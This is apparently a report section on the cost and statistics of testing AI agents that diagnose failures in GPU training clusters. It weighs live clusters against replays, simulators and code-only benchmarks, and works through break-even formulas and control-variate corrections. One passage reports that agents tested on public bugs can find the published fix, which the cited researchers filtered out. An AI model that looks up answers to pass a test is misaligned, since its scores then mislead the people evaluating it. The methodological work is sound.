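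*Maya* (Yarlagadda, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) models jobs without GPUs by predicting computation times from earlier measurements. It took 7 minutes to model a job on 64 GPUs and 25 minutes for one on 16,000, or about $0.37 and $1.33 on a 64-core server. Many ranks in a healthy job do identical work, so Maya keeps the cost low by running one of them and stopping the duplicates. Without this shortcut, modeling the 64-GPU job took about two hours. A fault makes at least one rank behave differently, so a fault test would lose some of the saving. Maya also produces a prediction at the end, so the agent has no running job to investigate.

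### Small real clusters

Two real nodes produce real driver messages, crashes and timeouts. Aljbab and Barrak (2026) used eight V100s on two nodes in *FAILBENCH* to study how training jobs survive crashes. They killed one rank's process in eight types of job with no recovery mechanism. Six types stopped in every run, and the surviving ranks waited about 600 seconds for PyTorch's watchdog. The waiting used about 40 GPU-hours over 30 runs.

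An evaluator can avoid most of that wait by setting a shorter time limit when creating the group of ranks. When Aljbab and Barrak set it to 30 seconds, the job reported the failure after 30 seconds. On 24 H100 nodes, this would cut the cost of the wait from $192 to $9.60. Setting the NCCL_TIMEOUT environment variable had no effect. A limit this short suits only tests of crashes and hangs, because it could also abort a healthy job that pauses to save a checkpoint.

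Aljbab and Barrak used real hardware, but they directly observed training recover or continue in only 10 of 133 workable combinations of job type, recovery method and crash pattern. For the rest they calculated recovery times, partly because the watchdog had killed the program before it could record them. In separate checks, restoring a job's saved state took 20 to 120% longer than calculated. The only faults they injected were crashes. They expect their findings about which jobs stop to carry over to larger clusters better than their exact overheads do.

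Scheinert, Becker and colleagues (2026) leased eight machines with one A100 each for *Beyond Microservices* and injected four kinds of fault into a system that serves a language model. Eight A100s cost about $12 an hour at AWS's reserved rate. The researchers compared 24 conventional diagnosis methods, most of them designed for web services, and the two that relied only on records of individual requests largely failed. The study did not involve training jobs or AI agents, but it is still a reason not to assume that success on cloud incidents, as in SREGym or ITBench-AA, will carry over to a GPU cluster.

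Unlike a replay, a small cluster lets an agent run its own probes and try repairs. Renting four H100 nodes for one episode costs $96 to $384.

### Tests that need no GPUs

Agents can also diagnose failures in distributed software from its source code. *DDBench* limits each attempt to $5, 30 minutes and 450 steps, so one pass through its 60 bugs costs at most $300 in tokens. In DistDebug-Bench, by Jiang and colleagues, the agent receives an incident report and the code from before the repair, and must identify the lines that caused the failure. Testing one agent takes three attempts at each of 120 bugs, or 360 attempts in total, and doesn't require a cluster.

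Most of the cost of such a test is human work. Three people independently labelled each bug in DistDebug-Bench, then agreed on a final answer. If each label took half a day at $1,000 a day, the 360 labels would cost $180,000, or $1,500 per bug. That is almost two thirds of the estimated cost of building a fault on a real cluster.

An agent tested on a public bug may also find the published answer. Jiang and colleagues automatically discarded any attempt that contained the identifier of the original bug report. This check initially flagged 102 of GPT-5.4's 360 attempts, and 4 after they removed all later changes from the code's history. Faults that an evaluator builds privately don't have this problem.

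The strongest agent in DistDebug-Bench, based on GPT-6 Astra, reached 86% of the faulty files but only 73% of the faulty blocks of code. Pinpointing the block would help with mismatched collectives, where the bug may be only a few lines long. An evaluator could build a similar test from training code and saved logs, but neither benchmark does, since their bugs come from systems such as databases and messaging software. A code-only test also can't include an overheated GPU or a faulty cable.

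### Checking scores as well as speeds

Simulator papers mostly report how accurately the simulator predicts the length of a training step. The average error is 1.9% for SimAI and 2.9% for Phantora on published benchmarks of up to 128 GPUs, and *Charon* reports an overall error below 5.35% for another simulator. Checking a simulator's accuracy still requires large clusters. Wang and colleagues tested SimAI against up to 1,024 GPUs, which would cost $6,144 an hour to rent at the planning price.

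Even if a simulator predicts step time with little error, agents may score differently on simulated and real faults. An agent might solve 60% of the simulated faults because the evidence is cleaner, but only 40% of the same faults on a cluster. To measure the difference, the evaluator has to give the same agent the same faults in both settings.

Running 20 of the faults live, once each, costs $46,080 in rent for one agent. If the live and substitute results differ on 30% of faults, the margin of error on the difference between the two success rates is about ±24 percentage points. Using all 100 faults narrows it to ±11 points but costs $230,400. An affordable check can therefore detect a badly wrong substitute, but not one that inflates scores by 10 points.

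A replay is cheaper to check because recording it already requires the evaluator to produce the fault on a real cluster. After saving the evidence, the evaluator can let an agent continue on the live job. This adds 72 minutes to the recording and costs $1,382 per fault, or about $27,600 for 20 faults. The live and replayed attempts then deal with the same occurrence of the fault.

This comparison isn't possible for existing code benchmarks, because a bug in a database has no counterpart in a training job. The evaluator could only check whether several agents rank in the same order on both tests. Running five agents on 20 live faults would cost $230,400, and five agents are too few to show much about whether the rankings match.

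### Fixed and per-episode costs

The estimates below are for a test with 100 faults. They assume that adapting a published simulator or emulator takes an engineer 100 days, and that a simulated fault takes two days of work, the same as a real one. On these assumptions, staff time makes up most of the fixed cost of every test, so free software or cheaper servers save little. The costs per episode include tokens, and the fixed costs exclude the live check.

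| Test | Published figures | Fixed cost (estimate) | One more episode (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live, 24 nodes | None | $238,400 | $2,376 |
| Replay of 24-node recordings | $0.14–5.38 per cloud incident in ITBench-AA | $330,600 | $48 |
| Timing simulator | SimAI: over 24 hours per step for 128 GPUs, later 23 times faster | $300,700 | $48 |
| Emulator | Phantora: one minute per step for about 240 GPUs | $300,000 | $82 |
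| Four real nodes | None for agents | $238,400 | $112–456 |
| Source code only | At most $5 per attempt in DDBench | $150,000 | Up to $5 |

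## Where the break-even between live and substitute tests lies

A stand-in usually costs more to set up than a live test and much less for each episode, so it becomes cheaper once the evaluator has run enough episodes. The break-even is

break-even episodes = building cost ÷ (live cost per episode − stand-in cost per episode)

This estimate assumes that an emulator and its faults cost $300,000 to build and that each attempt then costs $5, close to what the most expensive agent cost per incident in ITBench-AA. A reference episode on 24 nodes costs $2,304 in rent, so each emulated episode saves $2,299 and the emulator breaks even after about 130 episodes, less than halfway through the standard set. On 4 nodes the same episode costs $384, and the emulator doesn't break even until about 790 episodes, during the third agent's tests.

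| Episodes to break even | 0.5 hours | 2 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 nodes | 3,300 | 790 | 200 |
| 24 nodes | 530 | 130 | 33 |
| 128 nodes | 98 | 24 | 6 |

If the evaluator already has faults that work on a live cluster, the full $300,000 counts as an added cost of the emulator. If neither test exists yet, the live test also needs $238,400 of fault building, so the emulator adds only $61,600. Including token costs, the savings from replacing 27 live episodes on 24 nodes cover that amount.

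Cheaper live episodes raise the break-even point. If two agents examine each fault together, the rent falls to about $1,411 per attempt and the break-even on 24 nodes rises to about 210 episodes.

### Recording a fault once

A recording can pay off much sooner, because a live episode already produces most of one. Recording pays from trial number

1 + extra cost of recording ÷ (live cost − replay cost)

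rounded up. Suppose the evaluator spends ten extra minutes probing the faulty cluster, for $192 on 24 nodes, and half a day removing traces of the injection, for $500. With tokens, a live episode costs $2,376 and a replay $48, so the second trial repays the extra $692. On 4 nodes the extra cost is $532 and each replay saves $408, so recording pays from the third trial. It takes longer if labelling is slow. A week of an engineer's time per fault would delay the break-even on 24 nodes to the fourth trial.

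Researchers in neural architecture search, the automated search for better network designs, made the same trade on a much larger scale. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, the table of stored training results called NAS-Bench-101 took over 100 TPU-years to build (a TPU is Google's AI chip). Without it, each comparison of search methods would have taken from 1 to more than 100 GPU-hours. If a TPU-hour is worth about as much as a GPU-hour, the table saves as much compute as it took to build after some 8,760 comparisons at 100 GPU-hours each. That many comparisons is feasible for a whole research field but not for a single evaluator. Stored results also replace live runs more easily in architecture search than in tests with recorded faults, because a search method needs only the score of each design, while an agent may request a measurement that nobody stored.

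### Bias that more episodes do not remove

So far, a substitute episode has counted as much as a live one. Suppose instead that an agent solves 50% of faults on a live cluster and 60% in an emulator. With 50 emulated faults, the 95% interval runs from 46 to 74%, which includes the true rate. With 1,000, it runs from 57 to 63%, which excludes the true rate, so the extra episodes make the evaluator more confident in a wrong answer. The 2026 paper *Analytically Optimal Sample Allocations for Nested Multivariate Multifidelity Control Variate Estimators* warns of the same problem in engineering, where replacing an expensive model with a cheap one reduces variance but adds bias.

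A biased stand-in can still be good value if the bias is small. However many episodes it runs, its typical error stays at least as large as its bias. A live test with one trial per fault has the same typical error when

live faults = p(1 − p) ÷ bias²

For an agent with a 50% success rate, a stand-in that is off by 10 points is therefore worth at most 25 live faults, which would cost $57,600 in rent on 24 nodes. One that is off by 5 points is worth up to 100 live faults, and one that is off by 2 points is worth up to 625, which would cost $1.44 million. But the evaluator can't measure the bias without running some live episodes.

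### Correcting a stand-in with a few live episodes

Those live episodes can also correct the bias. The evaluator runs the stand-in on many faults, picks some of them at random, and runs those live as well:

estimate = live score on shared faults − β × (stand-in score on shared faults − stand-in score on all faults)

For example, an agent solves 56% of 50 live faults. In the emulator it solves 66% of the same 50, but only 60% of all 1,000 emulated faults. The 50 faults are probably a little easier than average, so the live score is a little too high. With β at 0.7, the corrected estimate is 56 − 0.7 × (66 − 60) = 51.8%. The emulator's bias cancels because it affects both emulator scores equally on average. The correction is wrong if the evaluator doesn't choose the live faults at random, for instance by picking the ones that are easiest to inject.

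The number β sets how strongly to correct. Its best value, with a very large number of stand-in runs or with the shared faults counted among them as here, is

β = ρ × (spread of live results ÷ spread of stand-in results)

where ρ is the correlation between an agent's live and stand-in results on the same faults. It is 1 if the results always match and 0 if they are unrelated. When the agent solves about half the faults in both settings, a ρ of 0.7 means that the two results match on 85% of faults.

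Statisticians call the stand-in score a control variate. The idea is much older than AI agents. *A Generalized Approximate Control Variate Framework for Multifidelity Uncertainty Quantification* (2018) cites work on it from 1981, as well as the 2016 paper *Optimal model management for multifidelity Monte Carlo estimation*. Engineers use the term multifidelity Monte Carlo for combining an accurate model that needs a lot of computation with approximations that need less. In AI evaluation, a closely related method is called prediction-powered inference, because the substitute measurement is usually a prediction by a machine-learning model. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses it to combine expensive human ratings with scores from cheaper automatic graders.

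### The best mix of live and stand-in episodes

With one trial per fault in each setting, the variance of the corrected estimate is

variance = p(1 − p) × [(1 − ρ²) ÷ live faults + ρ² ÷ stand-in faults]

Live episodes reduce the part of the uncertainty that the stand-in can't predict, and stand-in episodes reduce the rest. Let w be the cost of a stand-in episode divided by the cost of a live one, and r the number of stand-in episodes per live episode. For a given precision, the total cost is proportional to

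(1 + w × r) × (1 − ρ² + ρ² ÷ r)

Multiplied out, this has one term that grows with r, which is w × r × (1 − ρ²), and one that shrinks, which is ρ² ÷ r. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, which gives

best r = ρ ÷ √(w × (1 − ρ²))

cost compared with live only = (√(1 − ρ²) + ρ√w)²

Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger (2018), in *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization*, give the same result for any number of cheap sources. The mix is cheaper than a live-only test when the second expression is below 1, which simplifies to

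ρ > 2√w ÷ (1 + w)

When a substitute test costs $5 and a live one costs $2,304, w is 0.0022 and the threshold is about 0.09. Almost any relationship between the two tests then saves some money, though a weak one saves little. The table gives the cheapest way to match the ±5.7-point margin of 300 single-trial live episodes on 24 nodes, which cost $691,200.

| ρ | Live episodes | Stand-in episodes | Stand-in per live | Cost before building |
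|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 277 | 1,870 | 7 | $648,000 |
| 0.5 | 231 | 2,860 | 12 | $547,000 |
| 0.7 | 160 | 3,370 | 21 | $385,000 |
| 0.9 | 62 | 2,770 | 44 | $158,000 |

At the more cautious $48 per stand-in episode, the threshold rises to 0.28 and the cost at a ρ of 0.7 to $459,000.

Even free substitute episodes would have a limited benefit. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, for pass-or-fail scores, no unbiased method can use substitute episodes to multiply the effective number of live ones by more than 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²), however many it adds. Here ρ is the correlation between live and substitute scores. The limit is about 2 when ρ is 0.7 and about 5 when it is 0.9.

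Adding a second substitute test saves little. Suppose short four-node episodes cost $96 each and have a ρ of 0.7 with the 24-node results, while an emulator run costs $5 and has a ρ of 0.5. Using the four-node episodes as the only substitute reduces the cost of testing an agent to about $508,000, and using only the emulator reduces it to $547,000. The best combination of both costs $485,000, so adding the emulator to the four-node tests saves only $23,000 per agent.

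### Luck limits the correlation

A live result depends partly on luck, which no stand-in can predict. With the assumed variances of 0.15 between faults and 0.10 within them, a stand-in that reproduced every fault perfectly would have a ρ of 0.15 ÷ 0.25 = 0.6 if the agent tried each fault once in each setting. Averaging three stand-in attempts per fault raises this to 0.70, and averaging more can't raise it above 0.77.

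Such an agent therefore cannot be tested for the $158,000 in the table. Matching the precision of 300 live episodes takes at least 120 live episodes, which cost $276,000 in rent, because the luck in the live runs has to be averaged out. More live trials per fault would raise ρ, but each trial requires another episode. Reaching a ρ of 0.9 with one live trial per fault requires an agent whose results vary much less from run to run.

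The limit is even tighter when comparing two agents. Under the earlier assumptions, the difference between their results on a fault has a variance of about 0.30, and chance variation in the two live runs accounts for 0.20 of that, so even a perfect, free stand-in could save only a third of the live episodes.

Very capable agents are another difficult case. Dorner and colleagues show that if the substitute result matches the live one less often than the agent succeeds, substitute tests can replace at most half of the live tests. This limit would apply to a substitute that matches the live result on 85% of faults when the agent solves 90% of them. A substitute can even be worthless despite a high rate of agreement. If an agent solves 90% of faults in both settings but its failures in one are unrelated to its failures in the other, the results match on 82% of faults and the correlation ρ is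 zero. An evaluator should therefore report the correlation as well as the agreement.

### Paying for the extra faults

When ρ is 0.7, the best mix needs about 3,370 stand-in episodes, each on a different fault. An emulator could generate that many by varying the node, timing and severity of each fault, but most would be close variants, as in SREGym. Thousands of them might provide only as much information as a few hundred unrelated faults.

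The next table does not account for that problem. It shows how many agents an evaluator has to test before the savings repay a $300,000 emulator, if each agent's test has to match 300 single-trial live episodes.

| Nodes | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 agents | 8 agents |
| 24 | 4 agents | 1 agent |
| 128 | 1 agent | 1 agent |

On 24 nodes at a ρ of 0.7, the saving on the first agent is $306,000, which barely covers the cost of the emulator. The evaluator would find a ρ of 0.4 if live and emulated results differed on 30% of faults, the figure used earlier for checking a stand-in.

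A more modest design uses recordings. If an evaluator has 100 faults that already work on a 24-node cluster, it can run 50 of them live, chosen at random, and save the evidence. Recording the other 50 without an agent costs about $46,000 in rent. The agent then attempts all 100 recordings for $4,800 in tokens. At a ρ of 0.6, the result is as precise as running 61 faults live, so the replays save 11 live episodes, worth about $25,300. After token costs, the saving is $20,500 per agent, and total savings exceed the recording cost with the third agent.

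### Evidence from cars and robots

No published study gives ρ for faults in training jobs. The closest measurements come from cars and robots, where real tests are also expensive, and those measurements vary widely.

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared real drives through 138 intersection scenes with simulations rebuilt from the logs of those drives. The correlation (ρ) between real and simulated distances to the nearest vehicle was 0.995, and adding 781 simulated scenes gave the same precision as 807 real ones. For a four-legged robot, the method reduced the variance by only 0.3%, because the robot's errors in following a commanded speed had a ρ of just 0.07 with the simulator's. Training a small model to predict the real error from the simulated error and the commanded speed raised ρ to 0.62, but the training used 50 of the 200 paired tests, and the variance still fell by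 only 6%.

The driving simulator started from a log of the real event, as a replay does, while the robot simulator predicted the event from a general model, as an emulator does. Replays may therefore match live results more closely than emulators do, although two systems are weak evidence for that.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested two control programs on a robot arm that picks up objects. For the first, ρ was 0.72, and adding 700 simulated tests to 60 paired ones saved just over 25% of the real trials. The variance formula predicts a saving of nearly half. They fixed β at 1 and used cautious intervals that remain valid for small samples, and both choices can reduce the saving. An evaluator with only 50 live faults might want to be equally cautious.

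The second program had a ρ of 0.59 when objects started from any of four positions. When Badithela and colleagues left out the fourth position, which was harder than the rest, ρ fell to about −0.05 and the simulator saved nothing. Its results distinguished hard starts from easy ones, but not the easy ones from each other. The same could happen with training faults. A test set that mixes dead network cards with subtle slowdowns might show a high ρ that would fall sharply if the evaluator kept only the faults of medium difficulty.

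### Measuring the correlation

The evaluator has to estimate ρ from faults run in both live and substitute tests, and small samples give a poor estimate. If the estimate from 30 pairs is 0.7, the usual 95% range is about 0.45 to 0.85, and the best mix could cost anywhere from $226,000 to $575,000. Narrowing the range to about ±0.1 takes roughly 100 pairs, or $230,400 in rent, and the live runs in those pairs would already amount to a respectable live test.

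The pairs also count towards the final estimate. Cowen-Breen and colleagues start with a small sample or with data from an earlier, similar test, then divide the rest of the budget according to the correlations they find. With small budgets, their method relied mainly on the cheapest graders, and it added better ones as the budget grew.

A ρ measured on one agent may not hold for the next. An agent that mostly reads logs will probably score about the same on a recording as on a cluster, but one that restarts jobs and measures links can do much better live, so its results on the two will match less closely. Each new agent therefore needs some live episodes of its own.

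The cost also depends on the type of fault. Suppose half the faults need active probing and the stand-in is useless for them, while ρ is 0.7 for the rest. If the agent solves about half of each kind, the cheapest plan costs about $527,000 instead of $385,000. That plan runs proportionally more live episodes on the faults that need probing and weights the results to correct for the imbalance. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) develops rules for dividing a budget between a cheap rater and an accurate one, and reports the largest savings where examples vary widely in difficulty.

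### Testing only on live clusters

There is a good argument for skipping stand-ins when testing a single agent. Nobody knows ρ in advance, and estimating it requires live episodes. After 30 pairs, an evaluator with 100 faults has already run 30 of the 100 live episodes in the complete single-trial test. Running the other 70 costs $161,000 on 24 nodes, which is less than building most stand-ins, and the result doesn't depend on how well a simulator imitates a network card.

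Live tests can also become cheaper. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes stopping an agent's run once its outcome can be predicted from how earlier agents behaved on the same benchmark. The shortened runs ranked 16 agents in almost the same order as the full runs, with three agents moving by one place. On a cluster, stopping a hopeless investigation after 15 minutes and skipping the rerun would save 57 minutes, or $1,094 on 24 nodes. The first agents to take a new live test can't benefit, because the method needs records of earlier agents.

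The argument for live testing weakens as the number of agents grows, since testing each new agent means paying the full rent again. It also fails for the largest clusters, where outside evaluators would find repeated live tests hard to afford. Even an evaluator who tests only live should save the evidence from every episode, because storage costs almost nothing and the next agent could then be tested on recordings.

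### Relying on stand-ins alone

Some agents may diagnose faults mostly from records. In an AMD incident that Huang and Gu describe, a 24-node job crashed with a message that two of its tasks had died. Stored measurements showed that the GPUs on both tasks' machines had drawn about 900 watts throughout the 15 minutes when the tasks were supposedly dead, just like those on a healthy neighbouring machine. The agent concluded that the alarm was false. A replay could test that diagnosis completely, at a tiny fraction of the price of a live test.

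In another of AMD's cases, jobs restarted from a checkpoint ran 1% slower than fresh ones. The agent found the cause from a count of runnable threads, which averaged about 35 per node instead of 18. Most monitoring systems don't collect that count. The fault might have been impossible to diagnose from a recording without it, but an agent with access to the running nodes could have counted the threads itself. Confirming the cause also required a new run with corrected software, which recovered most of the lost speed.

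A second argument for stand-ins is that many buyers only want to know which agent is better. If a stand-in adds ten points to every agent's score, the ranking is still right. Ndzomga predicted agents' scores from a subset of tasks and found that the rankings held up better than the scores. For agents built on unfamiliar software, the predictions explained 65% of the variation in scores, down from 90% in an easier check, but still ordered about 90% of pairs correctly. However, predicting scores from a subset of the same tasks is easier than predicting live results from an emulator.

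The bias may also differ between agents. Dorner and colleagues give an extreme example in which a weaker classifier's answers are used to grade several strictly better ones. This exactly reverses the ranking, because every improvement over the weaker classifier counts as a mistake. A replay could have a similar but smaller effect if it understates the scores of the agents that are best at live experiments. If a stand-in matches live results on 85% of faults for every agent, only agents more than 30 points apart are certain to be ranked correctly.

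*PACE* (2026) takes substitution further. It estimates a model's results on four agent benchmarks from its scores on the most predictive questions in ordinary language-model tests, so a new model doesn't have to act as an agent. Choosing those questions requires agent results for earlier models, so somebody has to run the expensive test first, and nobody has done that for training faults.

### Choosing a design

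The purpose of the test matters most, followed by the size of the cluster and the number of agents. The suggestions below assume the prices used so far.

| Purpose | 4 nodes | 24 nodes | 128 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check new versions of one agent | Short live episodes | Replays | Replays |
| See how an agent investigates | Live | Four or five live faults | One or two live faults, then replays |
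| Measure the success rate of one or two agents | Live | Live, with all evidence saved | Live on a random subset, stand-in on the rest |
| Measure the success rates of three or more agents | Live | Live on a random subset, replays of all faults | Live on a random subset, stand-in on the rest |
| Choose between two similar agents | Live, same faults for both | Live, same faults for both | Replays to narrow the field, then live if affordable |
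| Measure consistency | Live, three trials | Live, three trials | Replays, as a rough guide |

Consistency has its own row because replays leave out the variation between live runs. Rare failures are also a poor fit for the mixed design. Luo and colleagues point out that their method estimates averages, so it can't show how an agent behaves in its worst cases. An operator who worries about an agent restarting the wrong job needs to test that situation directly.

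For several agents on 24 nodes, the evaluator can postpone the decision until there is some evidence:

1. Choose 30 faults at random and run the first agent on them live, saving all logs and measurements.
2. Let the same agent attempt the 30 recordings in new sessions, and calculate ρ with its range.
3. Work out the saving at the bottom of that range, multiply it by the number of agents still to test, and compare it with the cost of recording the remaining faults.
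4. If the saving is larger, record the remaining faults. Otherwise, continue with live episodes.
5. Run at least a few live faults with every later agent, and return to live testing if its results no longer match the recordings.
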